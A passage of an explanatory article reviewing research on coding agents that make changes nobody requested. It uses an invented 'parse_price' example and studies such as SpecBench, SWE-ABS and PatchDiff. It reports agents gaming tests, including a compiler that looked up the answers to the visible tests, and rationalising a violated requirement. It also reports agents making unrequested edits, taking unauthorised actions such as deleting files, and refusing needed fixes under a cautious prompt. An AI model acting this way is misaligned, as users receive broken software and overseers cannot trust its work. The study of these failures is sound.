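In the data-table experiment by Ma and colleagues, agents passed nearly every test while leaving parts of the requested library unused or unbuilt. This is closer to overfitting than to broadening the task. In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". Agents with access to the tests also neglected work that no test scored. In all three Claude runs without access, the agent delivered a manifest for publishing the library and 10 or 11 files of its own unit tests, but it delivered neither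 in any of the six Claude runs with access. The researchers distinguish this from reward hacking because their tests were sound.

### Specification satisficing

An agent can also violate a requirement that it has read and understood, even when doing so would not improve its score. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, call this specification satisficing, after Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough. They define it as a case where the agent considers an implementation that meets the requirement but commits to a different one that does not. The agent accepts the second implementation because it would meet the requirement under certain premises, which the agent has assumed and which do not follow from the task.

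The main example comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks. The task was to add a feature to cattrs, a Python library that converts dictionaries into typed objects. If some fields of a dictionary fail to convert, the feature should convert the others and return a `PartialResult` that records both groups. Its `refine` method then takes new data and repairs the failed fields "while preserving structured fields", meaning those already converted.

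The agent, mini-swe-agent with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which is what the task required. But it noticed that this would erase the record of the original error for any failed field missing from the new data. To keep those records, which the task did not require, it decided to merge the whole original input with the new data and convert everything again.

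That breaks the requirement. If field `a` converted correctly to 1, field `b` failed, and the new data contain 5 for `a` and a value for `b`, the task requires `a` to remain 1, but the merge changes it to 5. The agent noticed the problem before it wrote any code. In its reasoning, it called the choice "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable", then reinterpreted the phrase to mean only that the converted fields would still be in the result. The finished patch failed two of the 69 evaluation tests, so the task counted as failed.

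Here the premise that S′ agrees with S fails. On the agent's reading, the converted field may keep its value or take a new one, but the task permits only the old value. The agent had allowed an extra outcome for inputs that the request covers, and tests on those inputs exposed the error.

The agent could have followed its unstated preference for keeping the error record without breaking the stated requirement. When Wang and Zhang had it reconsider, it found a version that keeps the whole original input and applies new data only to the failed fields. This version meets the requirement, preserves the error record and passes all 69 tests. Preserving the record was still not part of the task, but it became a violation only when the agent gave up a stated requirement for it.

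To find such choices, the researchers interrupt the agent just before it writes code. A message, supposedly from the project's maintainers, asks where the agent has concluded that a requirement could be handled differently from what the task states. The next message withdraws the pretence and asks the agent to check each reported choice against the task. The reports from all 113 tasks gave four types of reason:

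| Reason | What the agent concludes | Reports, GPT-5.6 Luna | Reports, DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reinterpretation | The requirement has another reading, which the code meets | 36 | 77 |
| Narrowed scope | Some cases that the requirement covers will not arise | 22 | 95 |
| Lowered standard | A weaker version is good enough | 19 | 32 |
| Perceived conflict | Another requirement conflicts with this one and justifies weakening it | 13 | 23 |

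These counts are not a failure rate, because the agent was prompted to report departures, some reports describe a choice the agent had not yet settled, and nobody checked whether the final code broke each requirement. Two other coding agents labelled the reports, and one researcher looked only at the labels on which those two agents disagreed.

The intervention seems to help. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of tasks solved rose from 44.25% to 50.22%, averaged over four runs. In single runs, the agent solved 49.6% with the intervention, 43.4% when asked the same question without the maintainers' role, and 44.2% when simply told to look for mistakes in its plan. The first two differ by only seven tasks, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The result fits the definition, since an agent that has already accepted a choice has no mistake to report.

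The same question would probably not have uncovered the change to "-5" in `parse_price`. The question is about planned departures from stated requirements, and the agent had kept to every requirement in the request.

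## Whether more, hidden or agent-written tests help

A team that has shipped the agent's version of `parse_price` will probably test harder next time. It might write more tests, hide them from the agent, run more of the old suite, make the assertions stricter or have the agent write its own tests. Each of these catches some bad patches, but whether it could catch this one depends on which of three limits it addresses. A suite runs only some inputs, checks only some properties of the program, and has no right answer to compare against where the specification doesn't define one.

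### More tests

The tests in SWE-bench come from pull requests, where developers wrote them to check their own fixes and had no reason to guard against dozens of different ones. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used language models to write stronger tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They then re-examined 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, taken from the 30 highest-ranked agents on the benchmark's leaderboard at the end of 2025.

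The first of the method's two stages looks for relevant code that the tests never run. GPT-5 receives the issue, the developers' fix and the original tests, writes further tests, and checks whether any of them depend on incidental details of that fix. An analysis program then finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them. GPT-5 adds tests for any of these lines that the suite still does not run.

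The second stage looks for mistakes that the assertions let through. GPT-5 deliberately writes wrong patches that behave differently from the developers' fix but still pass the original tests. Three language models vote on whether each patch is relevant to the issue and whether its behavior differs from the fix. If a relevant wrong patch passes the suite, GPT-5 writes a test that the patch fails and the developers' fix passes. If a patch that behaves just like the fix fails the suite, GPT-5 loosens the tests it failed.

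One of these wrong patches concerned astropy's reader for QDP files, a format for data tables. The reader accepted commands only in capitals, and the issue was a request to support any mixture of cases, including for "NO", which marks a missing value. The wrong patch accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passed because no existing test used mixed case. This failure comes from the sampling limit, for which more tests are the right remedy. A test for "No" is sound because accepting it was part of the request.

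The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.78%, and at least one patch failed in 251 of the 500 tasks. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. Anticipating particular mistakes helped much more than running more of the code. The first generated tests, which targeted neither, exposed bad patches in 190 tasks. Adding tests for the missed lines raised this to 198, and adding tests against deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251.

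Two of the researchers examined 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. In one Django task, a "Save as new" button in the administration pages should have appeared for anyone with permission to add objects, but the agent's patch also required permission to change them. The request covers this case, but the original tests didn't include a user with only the add permission.

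The method is less suited to finding changes nobody requested. GPT-5's instructions require each wrong patch to have a logical connection to the issue. The models that vote on relevance must also dismiss a changed parameter if the issue doesn't specify its value, even implicitly. These are sensible precautions against unfair tests, but they make the new tests less likely to cover behaviour the request doesn't address.

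A version of `parse_price` that accepts "-5" might still get through the vote, since the change is in the right function. The new test would then need an expected outcome, which SWE-ABS takes from the developers' fix, since that fix must pass every new test. If the fix raised an error on "-5", the test could require an error, and the agent's patch would fail. But a user who gives an agent a new task has no finished fix to consult, and Yu and colleagues list this dependence on an existing fix as a limitation of their method.

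### Hidden tests

SWE-bench already hides its tests from the agent, so all the patches that SWE-ABS rejected had passed hidden tests. Hiding a weak suite doesn't make it stronger, but it does stop the agent from writing code to fit the tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference that makes.

Each of their 30 tasks gives an agent a written specification, a skeleton of unfinished functions and a suite of visible tests. The agent must build a complete program, ranging from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check features one at a time, and a second, held-out suite combines them. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test may require all three in one query. The researchers define the reward hacking gap as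 the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

In most settings the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points between its visible and held-out scores under three different strategies for directing its repeated attempts. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the program's reference version, although the fit is loose (R² = 0.21). Stronger models had smaller gaps, so current models may do better, but even the strongest model in the study had one.

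The most extreme case was a C compiler written by Codex. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and its own program looked up the answers there. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search procedure selected the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

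Such tricks were rare. More often, the features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that a join had brought in. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the agent that wrote it wasn't deliberately cheating, so "reward hacking" is a strong name for much of the gap between visible and held-out results.

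The held-out tests may not add any requirement to those in the specification and the visible tests. A reference program passes both suites, which confirms that the requirements are compatible. Barring extra requirements makes the gap a fair measure, because an agent can't lose points for failing to guess something. It also makes the held-out tests sound for the specification. By Result 1, any conforming program passes them, including one that does something unwanted on inputs the specification leaves out. The tasks couldn't reveal much unwanted behaviour of this kind anyway, since the agent builds a new program and has no existing one to disrupt.

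Hidden tests address the sampling limit. Hiding the test for "1,200" would not have changed the agent's patch, which didn't rely on knowing that input.

Hiding tests may also indirectly improve properties that the tests can't check. In the data-table experiment by Ma and colleagues, every run without access to the tests produced a real library, while in many runs with access the demo bypassed the library. The hidden suite checked no more than the visible one, but agents without access had less reason to neglect what the tests didn't cover. For this to work, the agent must not see the test results either. Wu and colleagues class a test as visible if its result guides the choice of patch, even when its code stays secret.

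Showing the agent more tests can help on one task and hurt on another. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible suite, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler rose by 25, and on several other tasks it barely moved. Wu and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in older repair systems, where larger suites prevented some bad patches but could also reduce the number of correct ones, because running the tests used up time needed for the search. Adding tests after the patches are finished can only shrink the set of accepted ones, but adding them while the agent works also changes which patches it writes.

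### Existing regression tests

Regression tests address the specification limit directly, because they add past decisions, such as the right result for "12.50", to the current request. But they cover only behaviour that somebody once decided to test. If a supplier's credit had gone wrong a year earlier, the shop's suite would probably contain a test for "-5".

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) give some idea of how much behaviour existing test suites check. They took 145 merged pull requests from the Python libraries SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). They made small changes to the functions that each pull request had modified, and to other methods of any class it had changed. A typical change replaced a constant or swapped one comparison for another.

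The existing tests caught 58.6% of these faults in SciPy, 54.0% in Qiskit and 16.0% in pandas. Some of the faults they missed may have had no observable effect. If we count only the faults that at least one test could detect, including tests written for the study, the shares rise to about 78%, 74% and 21%. The researchers chose pull requests with changed lines that the existing tests didn't fully cover, so the suites probably look weaker here than they would across each whole project. Still, these are mature, widely used libraries, and even SciPy's tests missed more than a fifth of the detectable faults.

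A project should at least run all its regression tests. Wu and colleagues report that when Wang, Pradel and Liu ran every available developer test, instead of only the test files that SWE-bench uses, 68 of 877 accepted patches failed. Running the full set takes machine time but requires no new decisions about what the program should do.

Regression tests can also be generated automatically from the old program to try to fill the remaining gaps. Wu and colleagues describe UnsatGuided, a repair tool that added generated tests to its search. It introduced fewer regressions in 16 of 19 relevant cases, but incomplete fixes improved in two cases and got worse in two. One danger is that assertions copied from a faulty program preserve the fault. For `parse_price`, a generator could easily produce a test that requires "1,200" to raise an error, which is the behavior the user wanted to change.

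### Stricter tests

The team could instead write tests that are stricter than the request and the old suite. Any test that distinguishes the agent's `parse_price` from the narrower fix must be stricter in this way, so it also rejects some programs that meet the specification.

An audit led OpenAI to abandon SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It found that at least 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks had tests that accidentally rejected functionally correct solutions. Some tests prescribed one particular implementation, and others checked for things that the issue never mentioned. The model o3 had not solved any of the audited tasks consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each task.

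Wu and colleagues warn against applying the percentage to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model had trouble with. The percentage corresponds to about 82 tasks, so about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks would be faulty even if the other 362 had no such faults.

SWE-ABS had the same problem, even though GPT-5 reviews its own tests. The researchers inspected the results by hand and found that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests that required details of the developers' fix. In one task, the testing tool pytest could crash when it displayed a parameter made of raw bytes. The developers' fix displayed a safe version of the parameter, cut to 42 characters. A generated test required the output to be at most 42 characters, although the issue doesn't mention length and the display function's usual limit is 240.

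Yu and colleagues corrected these tests before counting 2,184 rejected patches. Without the 53 tasks, the total is 1,683, about 15% of all the patches, so the main finding doesn't depend on the corrections. The researchers call 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%. As Wu and colleagues point out, this is the share of tasks with a bad test, not the share of valid patches that the tests reject, which could be higher or lower.

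A test that "-5" must raise an error and the 42-character test both require something the request doesn't specify. Most people would call the first test good and the second silly, based on what they know about prices and displaying text. Comparing either test with the specification wouldn't reveal that difference.

A team that wants the "-5" test would do well to state its requirement in the request. Otherwise the agent has to guess the requirement, and a correct solution to the stated task may fail the test.

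### Tests written by the agent

Coding agents often write tests for their own patches. An agent bases these tests on S′, the specification it has assumed. If it does so competently, the tests are sound for S′, so by Result 1 a patch that conforms to S′ passes them all and looks better supported than a patch without tests.

Agent-written tests can also make unrequested behaviour harder to remove. For example, the agent might add a test that `parse_price` turns "abc12" into 12. Its own patch would pass this test, but the narrower fix would fail it.

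The main experiment by Charoosaei and colleagues measures something close to this, with injected faults in place of unrequested changes. They kept the faults that the existing test suites had missed but that a language model could expose when it saw both the correct and the faulty function. For each fault, Claude Haiku 4.5 received the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it, and the diff between them, but never the correct version. It had up to six turns to produce a test that ran the changed lines and passed. The researchers then ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code, with the following results.

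| Outcome of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes only on the faulty code, so it enforces the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes only on the correct code, so it reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The percentages refer to the faults for which the study kept a test: 3,483 in SciPy, 3,355 in Qiskit and 9,578 in pandas. In each project, the tests enforced the fault at least 3.5 times as often as they revealed it. One fault in SciPy reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so a call with default settings raised an error. The generated test asserted that this call should raise an error.

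The procedure explains part of the difference. Haiku kept revising each test until it passed on the faulty code, so a test that revealed the fault could remain only if the model ran out of turns. Charoosaei and colleagues kept these failing tests to count them, but ordinary test-writing tools discard them. Users of those tools would therefore see even fewer faults revealed than the table shows. The faults were artificial and only one model wrote the tests, so the exact percentages may differ for other models or real mistakes.

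The researchers followed the fault-enforcing tests through later pull requests, and between 83% and 91% still enforced their fault at the end of the period studied. Anyone who corrects one of these faults will see a test fail and have to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong. A developer at the shop who restored the error for "abc12" would have to do the same.

Charoosaei and colleagues recommend taking expected outcomes from a specification, documentation or the pull request description where these exist. They also suggest that tools report a failing test as a possible fault instead of repairing the test until it passes. This should help when the code contradicts a written requirement, but no written requirement covers "-5".

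Tests written without access to the patch may also fail to check it independently. Wu and colleagues point out that a new test may cover more behaviour and still rely on the same reading of the issue that produced the bad patch. They cite an experiment on 449 tasks in which 229 patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 176 from GPT-4o passed generated tests. Of these, 50 of Claude's (21.8%) and 58 of GPT-4o's (33.0%) failed the benchmark's withheld tests. After further rounds of revision against the generated tests, more patches passed them, but the share of those that failed the withheld tests rose to 25.5% for Claude and 35.9% for GPT-4o. Both models are old, and some of the benchmark's tests may be wrong.

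Generated tests also have trouble separating good patches from bad ones in general. Wu and colleagues report results from SWEPatchTest, a 619-task benchmark that uses a large pool of patches to evaluate generated test suites. The best configuration produced tests that failed on the old code and passed on the developers' fix in 59.29% of tasks. The tests did this and also accepted every sampled patch labelled correct and rejected every one labelled incorrect in only 9.21% of tasks. The labels come from the original benchmarks' tests, so any mistakes in those tests carry over to the labels.

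Using a different model to write the tests may help, but Wu and colleagues consider a different model name weak evidence of independence, since two models may have similar training data or interpret an issue in the same way. They recommend recording where each test came from, when it was written, what its author could see and whether the agent received its results. It also matters whether anyone changed an assertion after seeing what the patch did, because an assertion fixed in advance provides different evidence from one adjusted to let the patch pass.

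Suppose a second agent sees only the request for `parse_price` and writes a test requiring "-5" to raise an error. The first agent's patch fails the test, and the user learns that the two agents made different assumptions about negative prices but still has to decide which was right. If both agents assume that the parser should accept negative prices, all the tests pass and the user never learns that there was a decision to make.

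## How often agents change behaviour nobody asked them to change

The `parse_price` patch is invented, and the SymPy patch that let imaginary coordinates through is a single case, so neither shows how common such changes are. Several studies give some idea, but their percentages can't be compared directly because they count different things. Some count behaviour that differs from a developer's patch, some count edits that no test requires, and others count edits or actions that go beyond the user's instructions.

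### Differences from the developers' patch

Wang and colleagues found the SymPy patch while examining 877 patches that three agents, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. All 877 were "plausible", meaning that they passed the tests used to judge them, whether or not they were correct. The researchers looked for cases where the agent's patch behaved differently from the developers' patch.

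Their tool, PatchDiff, gives GPT-4o mini both patches and the surrounding code, and has it write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It keeps only tests of functions that the project's own tests already call directly, since developers usually have definite expectations of those. It runs each test 20 times with each patch to exclude unstable results.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the patches, or 29.6%. Running all the developers' tests had not exposed 215 of these. The true share may be higher, because a small model wrote PatchDiff's tests and may have missed some differences.

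A difference can mean that the agent did too much, did too little, or did the same thing in another way. To find out which, Wang and colleagues sampled 77 of the 260 patches. They split each patch into separate changes of behaviour, matched these with the changes in the developers' patch, and identified the change that caused the difference.

| How the two patches differ | Patches in the sample |
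|---|---|
| Both change the same behaviour, but in different ways | 36 (46.8%) |
| The agent's patch makes an additional change | 21 (27.3%) |
| The patches have no change in common | 16 (20.8%) |
| The agent's patch lacks a change that the developers made | 4 (5.2%) |

Additional changes were about five times as common as missing ones. In 13 of the 21 cases, the agent's patch handled extra situations, for example by adding a special case or a safety check. In the other eight, it altered program logic that the developers had left alone. One patch for SymPy made the function `_check_vector` handle the input 0, a change with no counterpart in the developers' patch. Wang and colleagues say such additions could make a program more robust, but could also be unnecessary, violate the user's requirements or introduce new defects.

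The 27.3% does not measure how often broadening occurs. The agent's version of `parse_price` would probably belong in the first row of the table, because it and the narrower fix both change how the function treats commas, but to different extents.

One researcher then used the issue, the test results and both implementations to judge whether each of the 77 patches was correct, and consulted a colleague about ambiguous cases. They classed 22 patches as incorrect, 4 as correct and 51 as uncertain.

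Of the 22 incorrect patches, 14 did what the issue asked but damaged something else. In 11 of these, including the SymPy patch for `Point2D`, the fix itself broke existing behaviour. In the other three, the damage came from an edit that contributed nothing to the fix. For example, a patch for the web framework Django fixed a bug by removing a dictionary key only if it was present, but also repeated a line that adds an entry to a list, so the list contained duplicates. Of the remaining eight, six were partial fixes and two had plain coding errors.

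In the 51 uncertain cases, the researchers couldn't tell which behaviour was right, even though they had the issue, the codebase, the developers' fix and a test showing where the two patches diverged. One of these issues was about a crash in the plotting library Matplotlib when a user tried to save a figure with pickle, Python's standard way of storing objects. Both patches stopped the crash. When the user loads the figure again, its canvas is still accessible under the developers' patch, but under the agent's patch the figure has no canvas. The issue does not mention what should happen to the canvas.

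If the sample is typical, about 5% of all 877 patches did what the issue asked but clearly damaged something else, and about another 20% differed from the developers' patch in ways nobody could judge. These are rough projections from 77 patches, and Wu and colleagues caution that any such projection depends on the study's sampling assumptions. The agents date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

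### Edits that the task did not need

More recently, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 7,660 patches that GitHub's Copilot CLI had written with 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3. All the patches had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified or DeepSWE. The researchers divided each patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed without a block, they classed it as unneeded.

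On SWE-bench Verified, 11% of the code blocks in an average patch were unneeded. This average counts every patch equally, regardless of how many blocks it has. Across all patches combined, the tests marked 3,753 of 14,591 blocks as unneeded, or about 26%, so patches with many blocks must have had a higher proportion of unneeded ones.

To find out whether unneeded blocks affect what a program does, Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that called the changed code, and ran them with and without each block. Of the 3,559 unneeded blocks they tested, 89% changed the program's behaviour. Some raised or suppressed an error on inputs close to those in the task, and the agent's `parse_price` suppresses errors in this way. The other 11% were checks that had no effect or duplicated existing checks.

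Few of these blocks were left over from debugging. The agents wrote only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded blocks while exploring the code or reproducing the bug, and 83% while building the fix. One would expect this if the agents intended a broader fix than the tests required, although the timing of an edit doesn't show why the agent made it.

Developers also include unneeded code in their patches. Goel and colleagues applied the procedure to the developers' patches for SWE-bench Verified and found that 13.6% of the code blocks in an average patch were unneeded, slightly more than in the agents' patches. On DeepSWE, the shares were 21.5% for developers and 20.3% for agents.

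The comparison depends on how "needed" is defined, however. Under a second definition, a block also counts as needed if undoing it changes behaviour in the same way as the developers' patch does. The agents' patches did 4.5 percentage points worse than the developers' under this definition, but 2.3 points better under the first. The second definition favours developers because it treats their patches' behaviour as the standard.

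Both definitions rely on something other than the request. If the only test of the comma fix is "1,200", a separate block that handles the decimals in "12,500.75" counts as unneeded, although the user wanted it. But the agent's `parse_price` would get a perfect score, because its changed lines form a single block and undoing that block makes the test for "1,200" fail. The procedure can detect an extra block, but not unrequested behaviour within a necessary one.

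Better models don't reliably make fewer unneeded edits. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 solved nearly the same share of SWE-bench Verified, 81.4% and 80.6%, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks per task and Claude 0.34. On DeepSWE, whose tasks are longer, the models that solved more tasks tended to leave a larger share of unneeded code. GPT-6 Astra left slightly less unneeded code than developers did on SWE-bench Verified. The models also weren't good at finding their own unneeded edits. When Goel and colleagues asked them to justify every change in their patches and drop any they couldn't, the models removed 35.5% of the blocks that were unneeded under the second definition.

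In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put one or two small faults into each of 400 working Python functions and asked models to repair them. The smallest sufficient repair is to undo those faults, so it is known without relying on a developer's choices.

One of these functions had a fault in a single line. To fix it, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 that validated the inputs, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled curves. Both this version and the one-line repair passed all five of the task's tests. On average, the models changed about 20 percentage points more of a function's tokens (its names, operators and other units of code) than the faults required. Adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request reduced this excess to about 13 points, and slightly more of the repairs succeeded.

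This measures the size of an edit, and a large edit may leave a function's behaviour unchanged. Zhu and colleagues had reviewers who didn't know the repairs' origin examine 100 of the most heavily edited ones. Of the repairs the reviewers could decide on, 82.3% contained unnecessary edits and the rest were valid alternative fixes. This supports the measure for the most heavily edited repairs, but even an unnecessary edit may not change what the function does.

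ETH SRI, a research group at ETH Zurich, tested an even simpler case, in which the code needs no change. Its benchmark consists of 235 issues that developers had already resolved. For each one, the agent receives the issue and the repaired codebase. It may add tests or documentation, but any other meaningful change to the code counts as a failure.

GLM-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone about half the time, and most of the other models did so less than 30% of the time. According to ETH SRI's summary, models submitted unnecessary changes in up to 70% of cases. The worst rate was probably a little higher, since GPT-5.4 mini succeeded in only 24% of cases.

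The more successful agents usually tried to reproduce the bug before changing anything, found that it no longer occurred and stopped. Many of the others began editing at once. Even agents that checked first sometimes made unnecessary changes. In one task, GLM-5 found that an earlier commit had fixed the issue, then edited unrelated code to fix a bug that did not exist.

The user had told the agents that there was a bug, so ETH SRI tried a prompt that told GPT-5.4 mini to check whether the issue still existed and to make a change only if it did. The success rate rose from 24% to 77%. The researchers then tested cases in which an earlier agent had attempted a fix and got it wrong. Offered the choice between fixing the issue and leaving it alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no change in 70% of these cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 94%, although the code still needed fixing. The prompt seems to have made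 the agents more reluctant to edit without making them much better at recognising when an edit was necessary.

This benchmark measures how often an agent edits code when the request is based on a mistake. Most requests aren't, and some of the edits it counts don't change behaviour, so the 70% is weak evidence of how often an agent changes too much while fixing a real bug.

### What maintainers and users object to

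A project's maintainers know things about it that neither the issue nor the tests contain. Goel and colleagues cite a March 2026 study that found maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the agent patches that pass SWE-bench's tests.

In that study, four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches without knowing who had written them. The agents used five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because maintainers can be strict, they also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged, and they accepted 68% of these. The study divided each agent's merge rate by that 68%, so a rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, the agents' merge rates were still about 24 percentage points below their automated scores on average.

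Only one of the reasons a maintainer could give for rejecting a patch, "breaks other code", clearly concerns behaviour outside the request. It covers patches that touch unrelated code and cause breakages, and it accounts for only part of the 24-point gap. A maintainer could also reject a patch because it didn't properly fix the issue, which is a fault in the requested change, or because of poor code quality, such as verbosity or ignoring the project's conventions, even if the patch did exactly the right thing.

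The maintainers may also have overlooked some changes, because they had no tests or other automated checks to run and would have had to notice a change like the one to "-5" by reading the patch. On the other hand, they could ask for changes only once, whereas in ordinary work an agent or a developer would revise and resubmit the patch.

*Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors Meta's coding agent and corrects it in the middle of a task. To find out what needed correcting, the company's engineers first studied hundreds of sessions from everyday use, particularly those users had marked with "Dislike". One problem they found was "unrequested changes", in which the agent modifies something the user didn't ask it to change or edits files unrelated to the instructions.

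They then used a language model as a classifier to detect each problem in a random sample of about 43,000 sessions from five weeks of use. It flagged unrequested changes in 2,833 sessions (6.62%). In a comparison of two models, the rate was 6.55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers required at least 80% of the classifier's positive results to be correct, so a fair number of the 2,833 could be false alarms.

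Other features of the count make it too low. Meta's developers also use the assistant to explain and review code. Those sessions may involve no edits, so the rate among sessions that change code is probably higher. Some excessive editing may also have been counted under a separate category for ignored instructions, which covers 15.95% of sessions and includes agents that exceed the desired scope.

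More importantly, the classifier worked from the record of the session and did not compare the program's behaviour before and after. An edit to the wrong file is easy to spot in that record, but the `parse_price` patch edits only the function that the user named, and the agent would probably finish by reporting that prices with commas now work. The shop's user would have had no reason to click "Dislike" until the wrong prices appeared in the catalogue, long after the session had ended.

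### Actions that nobody requested

Some studies measure how often agents take extra actions, such as deleting a file without permission, rather than how often they change behaviour in the finished program. These studies are still useful here because they vary how much the user says about the limits of the task.

Qu and colleagues, whose scenarios include the deleted backup of production credentials, wrote 76 scenarios in two versions each. One version of the prompt states what the user authorises, and the other omits that statement but is otherwise identical. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 took unauthorised actions in 0.0% of the scenarios with the statement and 17.1% without it. When it ran Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 3.9% and 15.8%.

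The researchers picked these scenarios by hand and regard the result as an upper limit. In their main benchmark of 500 scenarios, which also vary in prompt style, file complexity and other respects, the effect for GLM-4.6 was 2.6 points, compared with 17.1 in the hand-picked scenarios. Stating the scope explicitly therefore helps, but how much it helps in ordinary use is uncertain.

The software around the model made a larger difference. Sonnet 4.6 took unauthorised actions in 27.7% of the main scenarios in Claude Code, but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks the user before it continues. A model's rate in one product is therefore a poor predictor of its rate in another.

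Lim and Neo (2026) tested newer models in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They took 100 real coding sessions from public projects, cut each one off partway through, and had a language model play the user from there. One condition bears closely on unrequested code changes, because the simulated user asks only "how" and "why" questions, such as why a piece of code is slow, and never asks for a change.

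Kimi K3 nevertheless created, edited or deleted files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the user asked Kimi K3 why it had chosen a silent fallback instead of letting the run fail, and whether another part of its design would create duplicate tasks. Kimi K3 agreed with both criticisms, edited three files and also made a change the user had never mentioned. When asked whether something was feasible, DeepSeek V4 Pro built it.

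A person who checked ten of the verdicts disagreed with three, each time because the agent had edited only comments or documentation. Lim and Neo still counted these cases because their definition covers any edit to a file. When the ten verdicts are weighted to represent all 300 sessions, only about 55% of the flagged sessions appear to contain edits that the reviewer would consider material. Ten verdicts are too few to correct the headline figures precisely, but the number of sessions in which the program's behaviour changed must be well below them.

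Some users who ask why their code is slow would also be pleased if the agent made it faster. The agents sometimes considered this in their reasoning. In a session about Docker, a tool for packaging software, Kimi K3 noted that the user had asked a question, guessed that the user wanted an explanation and "possibly implementation", then edited the file.

### Why a developer's patch is not the user's intent

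None of these studies measures how often a patch fulfils a request but also changes behaviour that the user wanted to keep. To measure this, researchers would have to run the program before and after the change on inputs that the request doesn't cover, then ask the user which differences were welcome. Nanda and colleagues had requests from real users but didn't run the programs. Wang and colleagues did run them, but used the developers' patch as a stand-in because they had no users to ask.

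That is a sensible choice for a benchmark, because the developers knew their project and had to maintain the result. But a developer's patch also contains decisions that nobody requested. Two of the four patches that Wang and colleagues judged correct differed from the developers' patches because the developers had included an irrelevant change, which the agent was right to leave out.

The developers may also have known more than they wrote down. Suppose the shop's own developer had fixed `parse_price` and kept the error for "-5" because the clerk had once told her what a negative price means. The agent received only the complaint about commas. Comparing the two patches would correctly show that the agent's version is bad for the shop, but not whether the agent misread its instructions or was never given the relevant one.

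Agreement between the two patches does not prove that either is right. If the shop's developer had also deleted every character except digits and points, PatchDiff would have found no difference between her version and the agent's, but the import job would still put the 1,200-euro item on sale for 1.20 euros. The change in behaviour would show up only in a comparison with the old function.

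## The unstated request to leave everything else alone

The agent's `parse_price` changed the outcomes of four inputs in the table, though nobody asked for those changes. They are faults only if the user wanted to keep the old outcomes, and users don't always want that.

### The frame problem

Researchers in artificial intelligence met this difficulty in the 1960s, when they tried to describe actions in logic. *AutoFrame* (Rivera and Meyer, 2018) quotes an example from John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who wanted to prove that one person could get into conversation with another. They had to add the assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number in the telephone book. With n actions and m properties, one might have to write mn such statements. The frame problem is the question of how to avoid writing them all.

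Specifications of procedures have the same problem. They usually consist of a precondition, which must hold before the procedure runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. Rivera and Meyer give the example of a bank account with a balance, a bank and a branch. The postcondition for paying in money, in the language Eiffel, is one line:

```
deposit (sum: INTEGER)
    ensure
        balance = old balance + sum
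```

A procedure that adds the money and also moves the account to another branch satisfies this specification. The author could rule that out by adding `branch = old branch` and `bank = old bank`, but would then need such a line for every property of the account. Whenever someone added a property, every procedure would need a new line.

Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter took up this version of the problem in *On the frame problem in procedure specifications* (1995). Their earlier paper, *"And nothing else"*, attributed the length and clumsiness of many specifications to the inability to say that a procedure "changes nothing else (unless otherwise explicitly stated)".

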